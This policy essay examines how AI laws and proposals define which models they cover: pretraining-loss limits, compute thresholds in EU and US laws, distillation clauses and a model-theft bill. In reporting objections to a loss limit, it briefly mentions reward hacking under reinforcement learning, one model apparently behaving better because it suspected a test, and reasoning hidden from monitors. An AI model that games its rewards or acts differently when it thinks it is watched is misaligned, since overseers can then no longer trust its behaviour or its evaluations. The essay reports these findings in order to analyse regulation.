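If compute no longer tracks capability well, regulators could use a measure that tracks it more closely. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it for voluntary industry standards, not as a legal definition.

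To calculate the loss, a developer takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale. The second model's perplexity is 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

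Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would agree on a loss level and promise not to go below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. They would then agree on the next level. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

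That level may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. If the recent pace continued, its successors would enter Pachocki's range about two and a half months later.

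Loss has advantages over compute as a measure. It accounts for better pretraining algorithms, because a more efficient method produces a lower loss from the same number of operations. It can also show general progress before anyone has designed a test for a new ability. However, developers can measure loss only once training is under way, whereas they can estimate compute beforehand.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses in reply, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The following figures for OpenAI's models, which 机器之心 reproduces, show the problem. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

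| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also points to the gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss does not capture such advances, which is one reason the proposal also refers to "other measurements".

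Kaplan also objects that a developer's choices in training and measurement can change the loss without changing how useful the finished model is. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company would lose little by letting it look worse. But to lower a model's scores on a broad set of capability tests, the company would have to damage the product or misreport the results.

Even honest developers' losses can be hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, the one that divides it into 125 tokens averages 0.8 per token and the one that divides it into 160 averages 0.625. Only the second would be past Pachocki's range. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference.

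Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could create a shared test fairly easily, but that deliberate manipulation would be harder to prevent. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would spot this at once, but might struggle to decide whether a less obvious change was manipulation or a legitimate new training method.

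Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Companies would have a reason to use more intense reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. If the rewards contain mistakes, this training can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better.

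Four models from one company are weak evidence for this, as Kaplan acknowledges. The largest model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it can let models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan's first two objections are better supported and are enough to show that loss should not be the only measure.

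Larsen and colleagues agree that the limit would be incomplete. They add that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they could not use in pretraining, so progress could be very fast once someone lifted or broke the limit. They still support the proposal because a temporary delay would give people more time to prepare and an imperfect standard can be improved. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

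### Nvidia's export chips

A developer whose model falls below a compute threshold through greater efficiency has not designed around the threshold. The clearest documented case of designing around a rule in the AI industry involves chips.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it handles. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, giving it a score of 4,992, and transfers data at 600 gigabytes a second.

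The next month Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing performance as the A100 but transferred data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The rule applied only to chips that reached both the performance and data-transfer thresholds, so lowering the transfer speed was enough to take the A800 outside it. Nvidia later made the H800, a similar version of its more powerful H100. The company did this openly and lawfully, and told reporters that the A800 met the government's test.

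The slower connections mattered less than the drafters had presumably hoped. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, according to its technical report (2024), and V3 was among the best openly available models of its time.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the condition about data transfer, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. It also added a test of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area. Without this test, buyers could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones, much as a developer might combine several smaller models. For chips of moderate density, one of the new thresholds was a score of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would also need a licence to export the H20 to China.

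Compute thresholds give developers a similar incentive. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that the EU's threshold encourages companies to optimise models to fall below it without necessarily making them less dangerous. But no developer is publicly known to have sized a model to avoid a legal threshold. Companies have other reasons to use less compute in training, since smaller models cost less to build and run.

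Anthropic's lobbying also suggests that it did not design its models to escape regulation. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

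No developer is known to have chosen a model's size to avoid the law, but this is only weak evidence that none has, because most still don't publish their training compute. If they did, researchers could look for an unusual number of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Even that would not prove intent. But companies plan large training runs carefully in advance, so a developer that had deliberately stayed below a threshold would probably have records of the decision, and a regulator with the power to demand those records could obtain them.

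## Legal definitions meant to catch equivalent AI models

A developer that deliberately keeps a model just below 10^26 operations breaks none of the American laws on frontier AI, because those laws don't apply to the smaller model. Some legislators foresaw this and tried to cover models below the threshold that are as capable as those above it. Their definitions work in different ways, and several never became law.

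### What crossing a threshold triggers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce any "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) that used more than 10^26 operations. New York adopted this definition almost word for word when it amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, a frontier model bill with the same threshold, a few weeks before the Future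 of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June comparison of the state laws with a draft federal law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote that draft, followed it in July with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which also uses 10^26. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, lists it as H.R. 9925 and pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

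| Law or bill | Training compute | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Duties in force since August 2025 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident |
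| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Pending in a House committee | Transparency and incident reports, with audits for larger developers |

In California and New York, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Both states define these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

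The FRONTIER bill has three tiers. The basic duties apply to anyone who crosses the compute threshold. A developer counts as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Large developers must also publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The top tier requires $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, and an independent organisation with a federal licence would assess the company's safety work. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts about five companies in that tier.

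The commentary welcomes the basic tier because the June draft used revenue alone to decide who was covered, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without having any duties. The bill closes only part of this gap, because the framework and audit requirements apply only to laboratories that meet both of its financial tests. A laboratory that spends $10 billion but earns less than $50 million would have only the basic duties.

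None of these laws bans large models. New York's comes closest, by forbidding large developers to build or operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The original Act also prohibited them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed that provision. The maximum fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

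Publishing a safety report costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little, so under Katyal's price model the company has almost no reason to build a worse AI model to avoid the duty. This may be part of why no developer is known to have done so. The incentive would be stronger if legislators attached heavier duties to the same threshold, and very strong if crossing it were a crime.

### "Similar or greater performance" in California

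California's first attempt, SB 1047, came closest to the approach of American drug law. Its May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained at that scale in 2024. The comparison would use common benchmarks for general performance.

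To count as an analogue under the Analogue Act, an unlisted drug must be "substantially similar" to a listed one in structure and, as most courts read the Act, in effect or claimed effect. SB 1047 had no structure test, so a developer could not have avoided the bill by choosing a new architecture, as sellers of synthetic cannabinoids avoided the Act by choosing a molecule that did not resemble THC. Benchmarks also provide numerical scores, which the chemists in *Forbes* lacked when they disagreed about AET.

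A chemist can obtain DMT and examine it, but no publicly known model had used 10^26 operations in May 2024, so developers would have had to estimate how well such a model would perform, then predict whether their own would do as well. The clause also did not define how close a score had to be to count as "similar", and it had no rule for a model that did better on one benchmark and worse on another.

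Because the clause fixed the comparison to 2024, it would still have covered a model that reached the 2024 standard with a tenth of the compute. The drawback is that it would have covered more developers every year as algorithms improved. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the compute needed to match a 10^26 model of 2024 falls to about 2.8 × 10^24 by 2026 and 7.7 × 10^22 by 2028. Many universities and start-ups can carry out a run of that last size, and the resulting model's capabilities might be ordinary by then.

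Legislators dropped the clause in June 2024 and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. This reassured small companies, which had been among the bill's main critics, but it also meant that an equivalent model trained for less would not be covered.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. One of his reasons was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The deleted words would have answered part of this objection, but not all of it, because a model trained only for biology might be dangerous and still score badly on tests of general performance.

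### New York's clause on distilled models

As signed by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, in December 2025, the RAISE Act defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered models that a developer made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model. The Act described this as training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, to give the smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities".

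This test depends on where a model's abilities came from, so the authorities would not have to measure the student's performance against a hypothetical model. It also deals directly with the problem that a count of the student's training leaves out the teacher's.

It can be hard to prove that one model descends from another, though. A developer that queries a frontier model millions of times has records of the queries, and the model's owner may have them too. But a developer that collects text from the internet will also collect a lot of text written by frontier models, often without knowing it. Legislators or courts would have had to decide how much of this text makes a model a distilled one, and how to treat a third model trained on the distilled model's outputs.

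The clause was narrower in practice than it looks, because the Act's duties fell on "large developers". Cooley describes these as companies that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on such models in total. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. A company that distilled a dozen models of that size would have owned frontier models, but it would have spent less than $100 million on them and so would not have been a large developer.

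The March 2026 amendment removed both the distillation clause and the cost test. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, another law firm's guide, quotes the memorandum Hochul issued on signing the original Act, in which she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Neither firm reports a separate reason for removing the distillation clause. New York seems to have dropped it mainly because the state was adopting California's text, which had no such clause.

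Uniform definitions help companies that operate in both states, and the clause could well have caused disputes. But distillation was already common among leading developers by the time of the amendment. A narrower clause, limited to developers that systematically query a particular frontier model, would have avoided most of the difficulty over internet text, though it would have had little effect without a different definition of a large developer.

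### Which computation counts

Legislators can keep the same threshold but count more of the computation that goes into a model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The FRONTIER bill has nearly the same wording. If a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model above the threshold.

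This rule could also affect companies that modify other people's models. Suppose a company fine-tunes an openly available model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The original run counts towards the total, so even a little fine-tuning might make the company a frontier developer. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 set a clearer limit. In general, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares the many people who make small adjustments from those duties, but the threshold is high. DeepSeek greatly improved R1-Zero's mathematics with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposed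 limit of 15% would cover a modification of that size.

The European rule covers distillation more fully than the American ones do. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, state that the total computation includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning", so if a developer uses a model to write training text, the computation used to produce that text counts. The American definitions do not mention synthetic data, and a model trained from scratch on another model's answers is not obviously a modification of that model.

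However, counting the operations used to generate the training text usually adds little to the student model's total. If a teacher model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses 2 × 10^11 to produce each token, generating a trillion tokens adds 2 × 10^23 operations to the student's total, a thousandth of the number used to train the teacher. A rule that added the teacher's training would catch the student, but it would also catch every small, harmless model that had learned anything from a frontier model, and it would count the same training again for each of them.

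In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warned that such ambiguities could become loopholes. They proposed seven principles for an accounting standard that would be hard to game, that companies and governments could apply consistently, and that would not discourage developers from reducing risks. Counting all compute can conflict with the last aim, because a developer whose model is just below the threshold would have a reason to do less training on refusing dangerous requests. Exempting safety training would remove that reason, but it would also give developers a reason to describe other training as safety work.

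### The European test of capability

The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the legal definition is whether its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact even if its training used far fewer operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

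An annex to the Act lists the factors the Commission should consider, including compute, the model's size, the quality of its training data, its benchmark results, its number of users and its autonomy. The annex also mentions the tools a model can access, which makes the EU's test one of the few legal definitions that take any account of scaffolding.

The developer of a model above 10^25 operations can also contest the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The duties continue unless the Commission is persuaded. The threshold therefore mainly determines who has to make the case, since the developer must show that a model above it is safe enough to exempt, while the Commission must show that a model below it belongs with the most capable. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent of either procedure.

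The Commission will often have the harder task, because it has to notice the model first, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to announce that its model matches the leading ones. The result also depends on how the evaluators run their tests. In AISI's cybersecurity experiments, the same models could handle much longer tasks when given a larger token budget. A fair comparison would have to give both models the same tools and budget, and a regulator concerned with danger would want a large budget.

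Comparing models with the best of the day creates a less obvious problem. SB 1047's standard stayed at the 2024 level and would have covered more models over time. The European standard moves with the frontier, so a model that matches the leaders this year may not match them next year, although it is no less dangerous than before. The compute presumption keeps some older models covered, but it does not apply to a compact model that was covered only by designation. If the concern is help with a biological weapon, for example, a model's ability to give that help matters regardless of its rank among other models.

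### Who can move the threshold

A numerical threshold in a statute goes out of date. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a threshold can be too broad and burden relatively benign models, or too narrow and miss dangerous ones. Changing technology makes both errors worse, because cheaper chips let more ordinary companies train models above the threshold, while better algorithms let more capable models stay below it.

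The AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

Under the FRONTIER bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the threshold but has no power to lower it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary, describes the official's rulemaking authority as narrow.

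This limit fits badly with the instructions that follow it. The Under Secretary must choose the threshold that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower the threshold, but at each review, held at least once every two years, the Under Secretary decides only whether an increase is warranted. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with 2.8 × 10^24 operations by the time of the first review, and the regulator could not respond without a new act of Congress.

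The sponsors may have wanted to assure smaller companies that officials could not extend the law to them, which is a reasonable concern because the basic duties have no minimum revenue. But the bill could protect small companies through its financial tests, which the Under Secretary can also raise, and still allow a lower compute threshold for the largest companies. Anthropic's proposal to cover large developers from 10^25 operations would work roughly this way.

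State law offers limited help. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad rulemaking power under the RAISE Act, but that probably doesn't extend to changing a number the legislature set. DWT also notes that an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

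### A wide margin below the danger

A law could set its threshold so low that even a very efficient model below it would be safe, instead of trying to identify equivalents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, took this approach in its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

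The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and cap further training of an existing model at 10^23. Developers would have to declare smaller runs, down to 10^22, and accept monitoring. Unlike the reporting laws, this is a means-based ban. It is also very broad. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the proposed limit.

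The separate limit on further training prevents a developer from using the whole allowance on reinforcement learning to improve an existing model's reasoning.

The margin between 10^24 and 10^26 is a factor of 100. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers would close it in about two years and seven months; at threefold a year, they would take a little over four years. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. A margin of this kind delays developers, but it can last only if it is combined with other controls.

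Using more computation to run a model could reduce the margin sooner. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute would usually make up for all of it. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility.

That limit constrains training more than inference. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed, or 5 × 10^23 a year, so an undeclared group of that size would need two years to reach the training limit. The 50-million-token cyber task from the last section needs about 10^19 operations, which the same chips could in theory perform in roughly ten minutes. Real systems are much slower, but a small group could still plausibly attempt many such tasks in a year. The treaty would thus depend mostly on the trained model being too weak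 to be dangerous even with a lot of inference compute.

Because of the wide margin, the treaty would stop developers from training new models above 10^24 operations for any purpose, even though most uses of models that large threaten nobody. People who think a single failure could be catastrophic may accept this, but those who expect the dangers to appear gradually, with time to respond, will find it excessive, and no choice of definition can settle that disagreement.

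### Punishing the copying

A bill now before Congress covers the act of extracting a model's abilities but not the resulting model, so nobody would have to decide whether the copy is equivalent to the original.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* responds to reports of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed distillation campaigns, some involving DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In April 2026 the White House said foreign entities based mainly in China were running such campaigns on an industrial scale.

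As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the "unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model’s capabilities" in order to copy, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet one of three conditions:

- it gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- it violates terms of service that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train another model.

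Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from circumstances such as their volume and pattern, the coordinated use of several accounts, or timing that matches the development of another model. The 2018 amendment to the Analogue Act similarly let courts consider price and marketing when deciding whether a seller of "bath salts" meant people to consume them. In both cases, legislators wanted to let officials test an innocent explanation against the accused's behaviour.

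The consequences fall on foreign companies. The government would assess who had carried out attacks and publish a list. The Commerce Department could then add those named to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, and the president could block their property. Just Security points out that the president "may" impose these sanctions but does not have to, which leaves room to bargain.

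Supporters present the bill as a remedy for circumvention. The campaign group FDD Action (2026) argues that China gets round American controls on AI chips by distilling American models when it lacks the chips to train its own. This is a fairly exact case of substitution, since the distilled model serves the same purpose as one the controls were meant to prevent. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that the public evidence doesn't show how much any particular Chinese laboratory relies on distillation.

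The main criticism of the definition concerns the third condition. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado objects that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and may prohibit conduct that poses little risk. A company could in effect widen federal sanctions by changing its terms. Maldonado would require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction, and add explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development.

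This seems right for sanctions. A foreign student who violates the terms of service by training a small model on a few thousand answers meets the bill's definition without threatening anyone's security. Officials would be unlikely to pursue such a case, but that leaves the limits of the law to their discretion, which was Schauer's worry about enforcing rules by their purpose. Maldonado's narrower version also has a drawback, because it would not cover a company that extracted a model's abilities through a single honestly registered account.

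A more basic limitation is that the bill protects ownership, and an authorised copy can be just as dangerous as a stolen one. The bill doesn't forbid an American company from distilling its own frontier model, or another company's with permission. It also doesn't reach copies of copies, because someone who trains on an openly released copy has never queried the American original. Just Security cites an analysis which found that Chinese laboratories adopt extracted capabilities from one another's open releases in this way.

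The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The vote was on 22 April. Just Security thought the bill might become part of the annual defence bill. The model theft bill had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a separate bill that would have federal experts advise companies on how to defend themselves against distillation attacks.

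### One distilled model under each rule

Suppose a foreign company trains a model with exactly 10^25 operations in late 2026, using a trillion tokens of text generated by a leading American model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The new model is somewhat weaker than the American one on its own but matches it when given a web browser and a place to run code.

| Rule | Would it cover the model? |
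|---|---|
| SB 1047's draft clause on similar performance | Probably |
| RAISE Act's original clause on distillation | Yes, but its developer would have duties only after spending over $100 million |
| American compute counts | No, the total is about a tenth of the threshold |
| EU compute count | Yes, by about 2%, if the teacher's work counts |
| EU designation by capability | Yes, if the Commission finds it equivalent |
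| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, at ten times the limit |
| Model theft bill | Only the copying, and only if it was unauthorised |

The first answer depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency rose sixfold a year from 2024, 10^25 operations in 2026 achieve as much as 3.6 × 10^26 did in 2024, which is well over the threshold. At threefold a year the equivalent is 9 × 10^25, slightly under the threshold, and the developer could argue that it could not have expected to be covered. That argument is weaker if the developer's model learned from a stronger one.

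The European result is also fragile for another reason. The model exceeds 10^25 operations only because generating the trillion tokens added 2 × 10^23. The company could argue that this computation took place on someone else's computers, or train for slightly less time. It would then have no duty to notify anyone, and the Commission would have to find the model and make the case for designating it.

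If the company had reached the same performance through better algorithms, without a teacher model, neither the distillation clause nor the theft bill would apply. The performance and capability tests would give the same result as before, because they do not depend on how the developer built the model.

The tools complicate nearly every rule because a developer can release the model without them, and a second company can add the browser and the coding environment a month later. DWT notes that under the RAISE Act, companies that only build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers. The first company would then have released a model weaker than the frontier, and the second would not have trained a model.

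## Whether a functional definition is better than a list

The distilled model in the previous example falls outside the American compute thresholds, but a test based on performance would probably cover it. Cases like this suggest that a law should define a dangerous thing by what it does. The full argument for functional definitions has five premises:

1. A list picks out dangerous things by features other than the danger.
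2. People can change those features cheaply while the danger stays.
3. Some people have a reason to change them.
4. A functional definition tracks the danger itself.
5. Officials can apply a functional definition reliably and in time.

The first three premises are reasons why lists fail, and the other two are reasons why a functional definition would do better. A compute threshold counts as a list here because it also identifies a model by something other than its abilities.

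### Why lists fail

Drug schedules fit the first premise well, since they list molecules rather than effects. American gun law fits it less well because it already defines a firearm partly by its ability to fire. It uses other features for narrower purposes, such as deciding which part must carry the serial number or what counts as a machine gun.

Training compute also fits the premise, but it predicts a model's abilities less reliably than a molecular structure predicts a drug's effects. A given molecule has the same effects whoever makes it, so a legislature that lists fentanyl at least classifies fentanyl correctly. Two models trained with the same number of operations can have very different abilities, so a compute threshold can cover models that aren't dangerous and miss ones that are.

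A listed feature is easier to change when people lose little by changing it. The buyer of a gun kit lost about half an hour. Opioid suppliers have switched to new chemical families more than once, but mephedrone had no obvious replacement. Heim and Koessler expected AI developers to lose a lot, because using less compute produces a weaker model if the methods stay the same.

The policy writer Dean Ball took a different view in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He compares compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. Banks generally want to grow anyway, whereas AI developers want to use less compute for a given result because compute costs money. In Katyal's price model, an equally good AI model made with less compute benefits the developer more than the original, so the developer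 will switch even if the expected punishment is zero. Anthropic's figures for 2026 support Ball on this point.

The premise about motives is strong for drug dealers, who risk prison, and for gun buyers who would fail a background check, but weak for AI developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, halving a run of 10^26 operations saves $35 million, while New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Ball rightly warns that thresholds give developers another incentive to cut compute, but the commercial incentive is much larger.

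However, the argument doesn't require a motive. It applies whenever something changes the listed feature, and better algorithms do this without anyone trying to avoid the law. The remedy has to be different in that case, because a provision against deliberate evasion may help to convict someone who sells stimulants as bath salts, but it would not cover a laboratory that had only become more efficient.

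### Whether a functional test finds the danger in time

A functional definition matches the danger only if the legislature chose the right function. The British definition of a psychoactive substance doesn't require harm, so coffee needs an exemption. How easily a kit can be converted is a good guide to whether it will become a working gun, but the danger also depends on who buys the kit.

In AI, too, ability and danger are only loosely linked. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, which makes language models, points out that a model's risk also depends on its training data, the setting in which people use it and its developer's safety work. General benchmarks can miss a narrow model that is dangerous only in biology.

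A legislature could instead name the dangerous functions, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. But that would be another list, and it could leave out an ability that nobody foresaw. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives an example from the development of GPT-3. Early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but the article argues that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a nearly correct answer may be useless.

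Officials can apply functional tests to drugs and guns fairly reliably. Once a laboratory has shown that a compound is psychoactive, later prosecutions can use the result, and anyone can measure how easy a gun kit is to assemble by timing a beginner. Testers can infer much less about a new AI model from an earlier model's results, so they have to test each one from scratch.

The results of AI tests also depend on how hard the testers try. AISI explains that a fixed limit on computation runs out on the longest tasks first, so a test can understate how long a task a model can complete. Carrying out a cyberattack in a test shows that a model is capable of it, but failing doesn't show that it is incapable, because it may only have needed more computation or better tools.

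Timing is a greater difficulty. A chemist can test a few milligrams of a drug before anyone sells it, but nobody can test an AI model until it exists, and thieves could then steal it before the tests are complete. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Tests during training would give earlier warning, but they could miss abilities that appear late. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, gained most of its skill in competition mathematics during reinforcement learning, after pretraining.

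A vaguer requirement, such as making developers write a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), would not solve these problems. Larsen and colleagues expect developers to find ways around a limit on pretraining loss, but consider it harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case because it involves a concrete number.

### The cost of writing and applying the law

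A functional definition can also be too expensive to use. The law professor Louis Kaplow set out the standard economic theory of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes laws by when officials decide their content. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, has its content before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court applies it to what someone did.

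Rules cost more to write, because the drafters have to settle the details in advance. Standards cost more to apply, both for courts and for people trying to work out what the law allows. The choice therefore depends largely on how often people will use the law. If a rule costs w more to write than a standard but saves a each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper once the number of uses n satisfies

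n > w/a.

For example, a rule that costs an extra $1 million to write and saves $50,000 per use pays for itself after 20 uses.

This helps explain why officials list drugs that an analogue law or a functional definition may already cover. In 2017, prosecutors in England and Wales used the drug list almost 200 times as often as the Psychoactive Substances Act. Listing a drug is worth the effort if it is common, but may not be if it has turned up only twice.

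For AI, Kaplow's theory favors a standard in one respect and a rule in another. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could feasibly judge the danger of each one under a standard. But thousands of developers need to know whether the law covers them at all, and they can find that out much more easily from a rule. This is a good argument for using a numerical threshold to decide which models to examine and a standard to decide what their developers must then do.

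Only the uses of a rule before it goes out of date should count towards whether it is worth drafting. A molecular structure in a drug schedule can last for decades. But if a compute threshold needs revision every year, that year's uses alone have to justify the effort of drafting it, which makes the case for a standard stronger than it would appear from the number of models alone.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how complex the law is. Critics often compare a simple rule with a detailed standard and blame the poor fit on the use of a rule, when a more detailed rule might have fitted just as well. A functional definition can also be a rule if a regulator publishes a set of tests and a cutoff score before developers begin training. Developers would then know the cutoff, but they could train a model to score just below it. If the tests were broad, doing so would probably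 damage the product, as Kaplan has argued.

Kau applied the distinction between rules and standards to the Analogue Act and compared the two on deterrence and fairness as well as cost. Deterrence and fairness matter more in criminal law, where someone who misjudges a standard may go to prison.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

Even if the costs of writing and applying them were equal, the definitions would make different mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 100 products are dangerous and 90 are harmless. A list catches 6 of the dangerous products and none of the harmless ones, while a functional test catches 9 dangerous products and 9 harmless ones. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous product and H the cost of catching a harmless one. The list's errors cost 4M and the functional test's errors cost M + 9H. The functional test is better when

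M + 9H < 4M, or M > 3H.

In other words, missing a dangerous product must cost more than three times as much as catching a harmless one.

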